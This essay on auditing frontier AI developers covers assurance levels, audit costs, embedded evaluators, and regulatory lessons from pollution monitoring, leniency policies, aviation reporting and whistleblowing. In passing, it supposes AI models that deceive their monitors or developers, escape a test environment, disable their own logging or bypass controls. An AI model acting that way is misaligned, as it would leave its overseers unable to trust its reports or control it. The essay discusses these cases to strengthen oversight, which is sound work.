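Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 was the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and the dates they gave for both assume that large investments begin soon. Some of them work for auditing organizations and had no obvious reason to call the two highest levels infeasible.

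The higher levels cover the whole company because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen. The auditor may examine a flagship product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company. The developer may change a filter or add a tool after the test. Combining parts that are safe separately may be dangerous, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation gains the ability to run programs. The computers that store the model's weights may also be insecure, even if the public product is secure.

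### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that a filter against bioweapons questions runs on every deployed copy of its model. It has 50 separate deployments, some for the public, some for particular customers and some for its own staff. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

At AAL-1, the auditor can send the same thousand dangerous questions with the filter on and with it off. If the model answers 600 of them without the filter and five with it, the filter works on that copy. The auditor must still rely on the company's word that the other 49 deployments use it. If one customer's version was deployed without the filter by mistake, this audit would not find it.

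At AAL-2, the auditor can compare statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that the deployed model is the one it tested. It can also read release checklists and ask engineers what really happens before a launch. That should be enough to catch a company that wrote a careful policy and then ignored it. But the auditor examines only a sample. If two of the 50 deployments lack the filter and the auditor picks ten at random, it will miss both about 64% of the time. If the company picks the ten, it can leave both out.

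At AAL-3, the auditor can examine any deployment, and automated monitoring raises an alarm when a filter shuts off. The auditor also compares the computing power the company owns with the amount its declared models use. An undeclared copy of a model would also use computing power, so if the declared models account for only 90% of the total, the company has to explain the rest. A small hidden copy might still fall within the margin of error, and a company that had corrupted the monitoring software could hide a larger one.

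At AAL-4, the auditor no longer relies on the company's monitoring. The chips themselves produce signed records of the software they run, and inspectors take some chips apart to look for tampering. Several audit teams work independently, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. Brundage and colleagues think such an audit could detect even fairly small hidden computing jobs. They borrowed the standard from arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can.

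The Illinois audits will probably need at least AAL-2, because many of the commitments they will check concern internal decisions that an AAL-1 auditor hardly sees. An AAL-2 auditor can confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. The auditor could still miss a fraud as determined as Volkswagen's, because Brundage and colleagues expect audits below AAL-3 to catch errors much more often than deliberate deception.

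### What the access costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. These figures are forecasts rather than actual costs, and the people who made them want more audits.

| Audit | Estimated cost | Share of revenue at $500 million | Share of revenue at $5 billion |
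|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | 0.06%–0.12% | 0.006%–0.012% |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more | 0.2% or more | 0.02% or more |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4, taking "several million" as $5 million | $5 million a year | 1% | 0.1% |

If the estimates are roughly right, even the smallest company that the Illinois audit rule covers could afford AAL-2. But they may be too low, since the roughly $400,000 worth of model access that METR used to investigate a single incident at OpenAI falls within the range for an entire AAL-1 audit. The time that a developer's engineers spend answering questions probably comes on top of the fees, and may be harder to spare than the money.

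Companies are already planning to spend far more on building the profession. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. That averages at least $200 million a year each, though it isn't the price of an audit. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

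**Delay** could cost more than the audit. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue expects a new model to bring in another $50 million a year. If it has to wait three months for an AAL-2 audit, it loses $12.5 million in sales, more than ten times the estimated minimum fee. Brundage and colleagues propose avoiding much of this delay by checking each thing as often as it changes. Auditors would review the company's governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. The developer would then wait only for the work that can't start until the model is final.

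The danger of **leaks** grows with access. When an auditor keeps secret documents on its own computers, there is one more place they can be stolen from. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to unreleased models would be a much more attractive target. Developers are vulnerable too. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two that have had research secrets stolen.

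An auditor's report can also reveal trade secrets. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for their trade secrets. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might explain why a model has learned to deceive its monitors, but the developer would not want its rivals to read about it.

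**Legal exposure** is the hardest cost to estimate. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. ITPro doesn't connect the lawsuit to any evaluator's findings, but the case shows other developers how useful a written list of their incidents could be to the state. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, but that wouldn't help a developer whose auditor finds a breach.

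### Seeing secrets without taking them away

Auditors can work on the developer's premises, using its monitored devices and taking no files home. Companies planning a merger already do something similar when they let a "clean team" read confidential documents in a closed environment and keep its members out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Restricting each secret to a few auditors reduces the danger further, but it makes the audit worse if nobody sees how the findings fit together. One specialist might conclude that the model is safe because its filter works, while another finds that some employees can turn the filter off. A lead auditor needs to know enough about both findings to connect them.

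Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to do well on them. Engineers can prevent this with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip where a test can run without either side reading the other's data. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, so speed may not be the main obstacle. Secure enclaves are more useful for tests with fixed questions than for investigations, such as finding out why an engineer ignored an alarm.

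Internal audit can reduce how much outsiders need to see. Internal auditors are employees who check other departments' work and ideally report to the board, not to the managers they check. They already know the systems, and showing them a secret doesn't take it outside the company. In the earlier example, they could test the filter on all 50 deployments, and the outside auditor could repeat ten of the tests. This arrangement is much better at detecting repeated false reports than an isolated one. If the internal team had falsely passed five deployments, the outside auditor would have about a 69% chance of catching at least one, compared with 20% if the team had falsely passed only one.

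Outside reviewers already use internal reviews this way. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. Its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Providing this probably took Anthropic little more than some staff time. But a reviewer who works from documents and written answers depends heavily on the people who wrote them.

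AI could also do some of the work. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argued in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that AI will be able to carry out many compliance tasks cheaply. A legislature worried about regulating too early could pass a law that takes effect only once AI can do most of the paperwork. An auditor might also use AI to summarize material too sensitive for people outside the company to read.

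The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows both the attraction and the danger. Three outside researchers had only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but these admissions are the researchers' own.)

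AI therefore seems better suited to searching logs and drafting forms than to deciding whether an incident was serious. A copy of the model under investigation is especially unsuited to that decision, since a model that deceives its developer might also leave things out of the developer's report. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to lower some costs, but they think auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing power as the risks grow.

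### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. An embedded evaluator watches a model during training and talks to the people who build it, and so can do much of the checking before the model is ready for release. The evaluator also uses the company's own equipment, so secret files stay in the building.

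In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had started work. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements differ a good deal, as Reuters, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* show.

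| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, without Anthropic's approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
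| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data, test results and records of flagged behavior; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models, including at least one in internal use only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | A report on released models only, with redactions at OpenAI's request |

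METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to the promise. It seems to be near AAL-2. AAL-3 would require access to the model architecture, which Anthropic withholds. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Its six weeks would be typical of AAL-1, although it will see some documents that Brundage and colleagues associate with AAL-2.

METR's work at OpenAI is also narrow. METR will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI conceded in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He also points out that none of the four projects tests whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. An Illinois auditor will have to determine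 that, so OpenAI's program is not yet much preparation for such an audit.

The main complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) is that evaluators have too little access to conversations at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantial. Zvi also quotes a condition that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently.

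Part of this is reasonable, because an employee may repeat a rumor or misunderstand another team's work, and a company shouldn't have to see every such remark in print. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. But the rule about contacting OpenAI goes further than accuracy requires, because an employee who knows of a hidden incident couldn't disclose it without letting the company find out who they were.

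Some employees may already be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, their colleagues may not know which conversations are safe.

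Anthropic's program has a different weakness in its evaluator's financial ties to the company. Accenture already sells services with Anthropic through a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and Anthropic will pay it directly for the evaluation. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation contract if it upset Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By contrast, Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI, only computing power, equipment and a place to work.

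These programs still produce information the public would not otherwise have. Three weeks after Anthropic announced METR's access, METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to develop new models faster. NPR reports that the assessment alarmed people in the field and led some to call for new regulation. It is unclear how much the assessment depended on the new access, but a company able to block unwelcome findings would have had a reason to block this one.

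The evaluators have also won the right to explain what they could not see. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This makes refusing a little less attractive to the developer while revealing almost nothing secret. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavorable conclusion whenever a company withholds something without adequate justification, as financial auditors can. OpenAI could more easily accept that rule if someone else decided which justifications were adequate.

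### Is deeper access worth the trouble?

Neel Guha and colleagues warned in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that lawmakers may demand disclosures and audits that are technically infeasible or poorly matched to the harm. AAL-4 audits are infeasible today, so if a law required them, developers and auditors would probably respond with paperwork that only resembled an audit. The risk of a poor match is greatest for a small developer, which might spend 1% of its revenue on an AAL-3 audit to answer questions that an AAL-1 audit could settle.

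That is a good argument for matching the audit level to the risk, and Brundage and colleagues make it too. It is a much weaker argument against audits in general, because AAL-1 audits already happen. If too many companies are excused and only careful developers pay for audits, careless ones can sell their models for less.

A more troubling objection is that auditors may not know how to use the access they get. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says that test results often reveal little about how a model behaves in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford and is one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that testing becomes less accurate as systems grow more complex.

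If they are right, a developer could give auditors full access and still receive an unreliable verdict on whether its model is safe. But auditors don't need a science of model behavior to establish that a filter was off, that a promised test never took place or that a manager overruled the safety team. They can establish such facts from logs, records and interviews, though OpenAI's evaluators have had the most trouble getting access to these sources. Deeper access therefore seems better justified at present for checking what a company did than for predicting how its model will behave.

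### Public or private auditors?

Some material may be too sensitive for any private auditor. A thorough test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon requires questions that would also help someone build one. Export controls can also bar some foreign nationals from seeing certain information. A government laboratory already has secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and it doesn't depend on the developer for future contracts.

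Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for these reasons, but they don't want to rely on governments for everything, because governments may lack expertise and speed. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have shown that public bodies can do part of the job, by finding problems before release that developers then fixed. In one sensible division, public bodies would handle tests for weapons and cyberattacks and the security of model weights, and private auditors would check whether the company followed its procedures.

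The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, sees a danger in letting the government test models at all. Anthropic says it tested its Fable model with officials and was assured that the model was safe, but the government then imposed export controls on it. The institute complains that officials justified the controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert evaluation. It calls the result "a licensing system in disguise", although the testing was officially voluntary.

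A developer that fears this outcome has a reason to show public testers as little as it can, just as a firm conceals an incident when reporting it would delay a launch. Private auditors don't entirely remove this fear, since the state can obtain their reports. The government could reduce the fear by requiring a written technical finding before it restricts a model and letting the developer respond to that finding. The model could still be restricted, but the developer would know what kind of evidence could lead to a restriction.

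## Which kinds of check produce truthful reports at lower burden?

Even an auditor with full access can't read everything a large developer records, so someone has to decide which models and logs to examine, and when. Regulators in other fields have tried to learn more from the same effort by sending inspectors to the most likely offenders, replacing visits with automatic measurement, treating firms that admit violations more leniently, and encouraging employees to report wrongdoing.

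### Inspecting the likeliest offenders

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with government inspections in Gujarat, the Indian state where researchers also tested new rules for pollution auditors. The state's pollution regulator doubled the rate of inspection at one group of plants, but had to assign the extra visits at random instead of choosing where its inspectors went. Compliance at those plants rose only slightly.

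Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits did so little because they went to the wrong plants. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. When it chose, the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, while the plants it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. It also seldom punished plants only slightly over the limit, so an extra visit gave those plants little reason to clean up.

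Suppose five of 100 plants are extreme polluters. Twenty random visits will reach one of them on average. If the regulator instead uses past readings and complaints to choose 20 plants, and four of the five are among them, the same number of visits will reach four. In simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. That figure depends on a model fitted to the experiment, because nobody tested the two policies against each other.

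Targeting depends on good information, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. A regulator that inspects only the plants it suspects will keep missing polluters that have learned to look clean, and it will never learn how common violations are among the rest. Some random visits are therefore worth keeping, even if they find fewer violations. The experiment measured pollution, not the honesty of reports, so it is only indirect evidence about disclosure.

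Only a few companies will count as large frontier developers, so the choice of where to look within a company matters more than the choice between companies. A developer might run 200 internal deployments of its models, 20 of which give a model broad access to the company's systems. Suppose five of the 200 had an unreported incident, including four of the 20 with broad access. An auditor who never overlooks an incident would find an average of 0.25 by examining ten of the 200 at random, and an average of two by examining ten of the 20.

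The auditor would need to identify risky deployments from evidence that the developer can't easily manipulate, such as access permissions, cloud bills, complaints from outside victims and tips from employees. A list that the developer wrote for the audit could leave out the worst cases. Past incident reports are also a poor guide, because relying on them would discourage reporting.

### Measuring without gaps

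Firms may behave better on the days they are inspected. American air monitoring shows how large this effect can be when everyone knows the dates. The EPA allowed many fine-particle monitors to run only one day in six and published the calendar a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

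Satellites detected 1.6% more particle pollution on days when the monitors were off. The monitors' six-day schedule is the likely cause, since nothing else in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle. Zou found no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared after a monitor closed. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual legal limit and was close to zero when the air had been clean, which suggests that someone was reducing pollution on monitored days only when a bad reading would matter.

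Local governments may often have been responsible. The EPA judges whole counties by these readings, and a county that fails faces restrictions on new factories and may lose highway money. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning, which asks residents to drive less and save energy, on days when the monitors were running. If the warnings reduce pollution, as Zou presumes, this timing makes the readings less representative of the air people normally breathe.

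The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) made the same kind of comparison with newer data, and its results only partly agree with Zou's.

| How often the monitor runs | Extra pollution when it is off, 2001–2013 (Zou) | Extra pollution when it is off, 2014–2020 (inspector general) |
|---|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
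| One day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant | About 9% |
| Every day | No gap on the days when other monitors were off | About 4% on days when the monitor was out of service |

The two studies therefore disagree about which schedules are vulnerable. The figure for daily monitors is the hardest to interpret, because those monitors have no scheduled days off. An agency might schedule maintenance for a day when it expects bad air, but heavy smoke could also disable a monitor. The EPA Office of Inspector General found no proof of malicious behavior at any particular site. The EPA's air office said its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses. The EPA nevertheless stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024.

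In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou found stronger evidence that some agencies switch monitors off strategically. They compared the timing of shutdowns with local governments' own pollution warnings. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with a warning. After examining more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that behaved similarly.

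Ordinary audits are unlikely to catch this. When EPA staff reviewed the Bay Area air district's monitoring in 2024, they examined about 20 data points in detail. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the district would submit about 446,000 data points over three years for fine particles alone.

A rule for handling missing data can discourage gaps in reporting without extra inspection. In a Resources podcast, Zou said that if a power plant's emissions monitor is out of service too often, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest recent reading under its Acid Rain Program. A plant that switches off its monitor to hide high emissions is therefore still charged for high emissions. Zou said that compliance with the data rules is very high, though other features of the program may have contributed.

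### What automation fixed in China

In China, local environmental offices used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central government, which did not validate them. Local officials, whose promotions depended partly on meeting targets, could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. Starting in 2012, the government connected the monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time.

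Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately after a city automated its monitors, and stayed higher. Across 654 stations in 123 cities, the increase was 35 micrograms per cubic meter, compared with an average of 99.5 after automation (Greenstone and colleagues, 2019, working paper). Satellite readings did not jump on the same dates, and the instruments that measured these particles stayed the same, so officials had almost certainly been leaving roughly a third of the pollution out of their reports.

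When the researchers looked at 74 cities separately, they found statistically clear under-reporting in 33. It tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities, which had the most reason to under-report.

Automation made it much harder to alter a monitor's readings after they were taken, but some officials then interfered with the monitor itself. In Xi'an, district officials secretly copied the key to a monitoring station while the station was being moved, according to Caixin Global's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017). They returned repeatedly between March and June 2016 to stuff cotton yarn into the samplers, according to a court summary on InforMEA, an online library of environmental law.

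Another method is to win over the company that runs the monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026), a conference paper, found that some Chinese cities gave other contracts to the firms that operated their monitoring stations, and that air pollution fell noticeably around the time they signed those contracts. An AI auditor that hopes to sell other services to the developer has a similar conflict of interest.

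Better measurement may also change nothing if nobody acts on it. Researchers in the Gujarati city of Surat randomly chose which of about 350 industrial plants would install continuous monitors. IGC's *Building environmental regulation that enables growth* reports that the monitors had no effect on emissions in the short term. Gujarat later created a market in which plants had to hold permits for what they emitted, so a higher reading cost a plant money. Plants in the market cut emissions by 20% to 30% relative to plants under the old rules, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

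### Which facts about AI could a machine record?

Continuous measurement can cost much less per reading than occasional measurement. According to 1993 EPA figures that Zou cites, a particle monitor cost about $21,000 a year if it ran one day in six and $41,000 if it ran every day, so six times as many readings cost about twice as much. AI developers already record much of what their computers do, so the extra cost might again be modest, but those records contain only some of what a regulator wants to know.

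| Subject | What software could log | What a person would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Which chips ran, and for how long | Whether computing spent on producing training data counts toward the legal threshold |
| Safety filters | When each deployment had its filter on | Whether the filter is good enough |
| Promised tests | The date, the model version and every score | Whether the test was hard enough |
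| AI agents at work | Commands, changed files and interruptions in the log | Whether the model was deceiving its developer |
| Incidents | When staff opened a case and who saw it | Whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased" |

Logs are valuable mainly because they remove some of the developer's discretion. A regulator that can see every score from a test can check whether the company published only the lowest one. But even with a log, someone still has to judge whether an AI agent that bypassed a control was deceiving anyone.

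The developer would also have to be unable to rewrite the log later without detection. It could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each hour's log, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any later change to the file would produce a different fingerprint, but the fingerprint wouldn't reveal the file's contents. This would be far less intrusive than giving outsiders the logs themselves. It would not reveal activity that was never logged, such as an agent running on a machine that was never connected to the logging system. Auditors would need to look for such machines in person. A rule that treats missing hours as if the filter had been off would discourage deliberate outages.

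### Going easier on firms that confess

Some information exists only in people's heads or in files that no monitor covers, and a regulator may get it sooner by offering leniency. Under its audit policy, in its present form since 2000, the EPA waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds its own violation through a regular compliance program, reports it within 21 days and promptly fixes it. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets a 75% reduction in that part. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

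When a company confesses to breaking a rule, the EPA can still take back whatever the company saved by breaking it. Suppose a developer could save $100,000 by skipping a safety test that its framework promised, with a 20% chance of being caught and fined $1 million. The expected fine is $200,000, so skipping the test doesn't pay. If the state waived the fine for everyone who confessed, the developer could skip the test, confess the next day and keep the $100,000. Taking back the savings removes that incentive, although it may be hard to estimate what an AI company gained by launching a month early.

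Research on the EPA's self-audit policy suggests that leniency brings in more reports, but not necessarily the important ones. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies disclosed tended to be more minor than those the EPA found itself, and were often paperwork failures. Companies may have been hiding their worst violations. But EPA inspectors also look for serious problems, so the two sets of violations would probably differ somewhat even if every company were honest.

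Leniency seems to work best when companies already fear inspection. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement. Their later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), found that facilities that reported themselves also tended to improve their compliance. Neither was an experiment, and well-managed companies may simply be more likely both to confess and to improve. Still, we would expect the first result if companies weigh the consequences of confessing against the risk of being caught.

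AI laws could not copy the EPA's policy exactly, because that policy generally rewards companies for discovering violations they had no legal duty to monitor for. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so a leniency rule would have to reduce the penalty for any breach that a required report reveals, such as a failure to follow the developer's own framework.

A regulator could test whether a developer is reporting only trivial faults by comparing its reports with what auditors find in random checks. If half of the incidents the auditors find are serious but only 5% of those the developer reports are, the developer is probably leaving out serious ones. The comparison is reliable only if there are a fair number of incidents and both sides use the same definition of "serious", preferably one based on facts such as how long logging was off.

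### Reports that cannot be used against the person who files them

Aviation separates learning from punishment more completely. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land, killing everyone aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had gone only to United's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

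NASA removes names from the reports it receives through the Aviation Safety Reporting System before it shares what it has learned from them. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, provided the mistake was unintentional and the pilot's recent record is clean. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

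That number shows that people will report mistakes when doing so is safe, but nobody can say how many accidents the system has prevented. The reports are also a poor measure of how often incidents occur, because people choose what to report and may file mainly to gain protection. Pilots also have reason to be candid because they are on the plane, whereas an AI company's managers do not share the risk of their mistakes so directly.

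In the closest AI equivalent, a body without the power to fine anyone would take reports from individual engineers rather than companies. An engineer could describe a model that had escaped a test environment without first deciding whether the event met SB 53's definition. California said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet that definition, but other developers could learn from that kind of event. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) think California will need to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider how to sort that information one of the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk.

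California law currently keeps incident reports from the public, but it doesn't rule out action by the attorney general based on what they reveal. A safety regulator might reasonably want to keep the option of punishing companies for what a report reveals while giving up that option for their employees.

### Learning from insiders

Whistleblowing places almost no extra burden on an honest company, and an employee who saw the logs can tell a regulator more than an inspector would find in a week. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

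Rewards seem to encourage employees to expose fraud. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Much health care fraud involves government money, and federal law gives people who expose such fraud a share of what the government recovers. Health care differs in other ways too, and the study could include only frauds that came to light. But the gap is large, and a reward would plausibly matter to employees who risk their jobs by speaking up. In 82% of cases where the employee was named, they said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their job change significantly.

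SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't reward them. If California paid them up to 30% of a penalty, as the SEC does when penalties exceed $1 million, they could receive at most $300,000 per violation, because SB 53 caps each penalty at $1 million. An engineer with $3 million in unvested shares would risk ten times that by coming forward. Rewards would therefore matter much more if the penalties were larger.

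The law's protection is also narrower than it first appears. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments restricted who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The enacted text protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the company's servers and notices that a model has disabled its own logging may not.

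"Illusion" is probably too strong, because California's general whistleblower law already protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the government, which should include violations of SB 53. The gap is most serious when something dangerous happens but no law is broken, as the state believes was true of the attack on Hugging Face. A server engineer who reported such an event could be protected by neither SB 53 nor the general law.

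Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. This helps when senior managers don't know about a problem, but much less when they know and prefer to keep it quiet. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, extend to contractors and former employees and let them report directly to the authorities.

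Tips also create work, because someone with technical knowledge has to sort the serious reports from the mistaken ones. And a company that fears leaks may let fewer people see its safety logs, which leaves fewer to notice a problem. Auditors could watch for this by asking how many employees can read the logs and whether that number has fallen.

### A design for one large developer

The following design combines the measures above for a hypothetical developer with $5 billion in yearly revenue and 200 internal deployments of its models, 20 of which have broad access to its systems. The figures are invented unless otherwise stated.

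1. Every three months, the developer files a short standard form. It lists large training runs, deployments, promised tests and their dates, hours of missing logs, and the share of agent logs that staff reviewed.
2. Software keeps the underlying logs and sends their fingerprints to the regulator. Missing hours count as hours without safeguards.
3. An auditor whom the regulator assigns examines up to 20 deployments each quarter without notice. The auditor draws ten at random from all 200 and ten from the 20 with broad access.
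4. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours pays only a quarter of the normal fine for any breach the report reveals. The discount shrinks with delay and disappears once the auditor has selected that deployment.
5. Knowingly hiding an incident carries a penalty of up to 3% of revenue, the same share as the European maximum. Here that is $150 million.
6. Any worker, including a contractor, can report to the regulator and is protected if the report is mistaken but reasonable.

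The filing and logs might cost $700,000 a year. An AAL-2 audit might cost another $1 million, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. Together they would cost about 0.03% of revenue, or about 0.1% even if the real cost were three times as high.

Now suppose the developer has an incident to report. Dealing with the regulator's questions costs $150,000 and the reduced fine is $250,000, for a total of $400,000. If the report also delays a launch, as it might under the developer's own framework, the delay costs another $20 million. If the developer hides the incident, an auditor examining the right deployment has a 50% chance of noticing it, and there is a 10% chance that an employee will reveal it during the year.

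| Where the incident happened | Chance of discovery within a year | Expected penalty for hiding it, if the maximum is $1 million | Expected penalty for hiding it, if the maximum is $150 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deployment with broad access | 73% | $730,000 | $110 million |
| Any other deployment | 19% | $190,000 | $28 million |

With a maximum penalty of $1 million, the developer would report an incident in a deployment with broad access but hide one in an ordinary deployment. It would hide both if reporting delayed the launch. With a maximum of $150 million, it would report in every case. The penalty would have to exceed about $109 million, or 2.2% of revenue, for the developer to report an incident in an ordinary deployment when reporting would delay the launch.

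A penalty of that size also gives the developer more reason to conceal an incident carefully or to avoid discovering it. Tamper-evident logs are meant to make concealment harder. The developer states on the form whether staff reviewed the logs, and the auditor can check that claim. Skipping a promised review would need to carry a separate, substantial fine. The largest penalty should apply only when the regulator can prove that the developer knew of the incident. Otherwise an honest mistake could be punished as heavily as a lie, and engineers might stop writing down their doubts.

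Nobody has tested this combination on an AI developer or on any other firm. The evidence for its parts varies a good deal.

| Part of the design | What researchers have tested | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Short standard filing | Lighter tax reporting reduced avoidance among tiny Finnish businesses | That it would make a large developer more candid |
| Automatic logs | Reported pollution rose sharply when Chinese cities automated their monitors | That developers' logs could be made complete and hard to fake |
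| Penalizing gaps in the logs | The Acid Rain Program uses such a rule, but without a controlled comparison | That it would work for AI |
| Assigned auditors and unannounced checks | An experiment in Gujarat cut false reports, using a package that also included fixed pay and back-checks | That it works for software, and with few qualified auditors |
| Mixing targeted and random checks | Simulations based on the Gujarat inspections favor targeting | The even split, and the use of system access as the signal |
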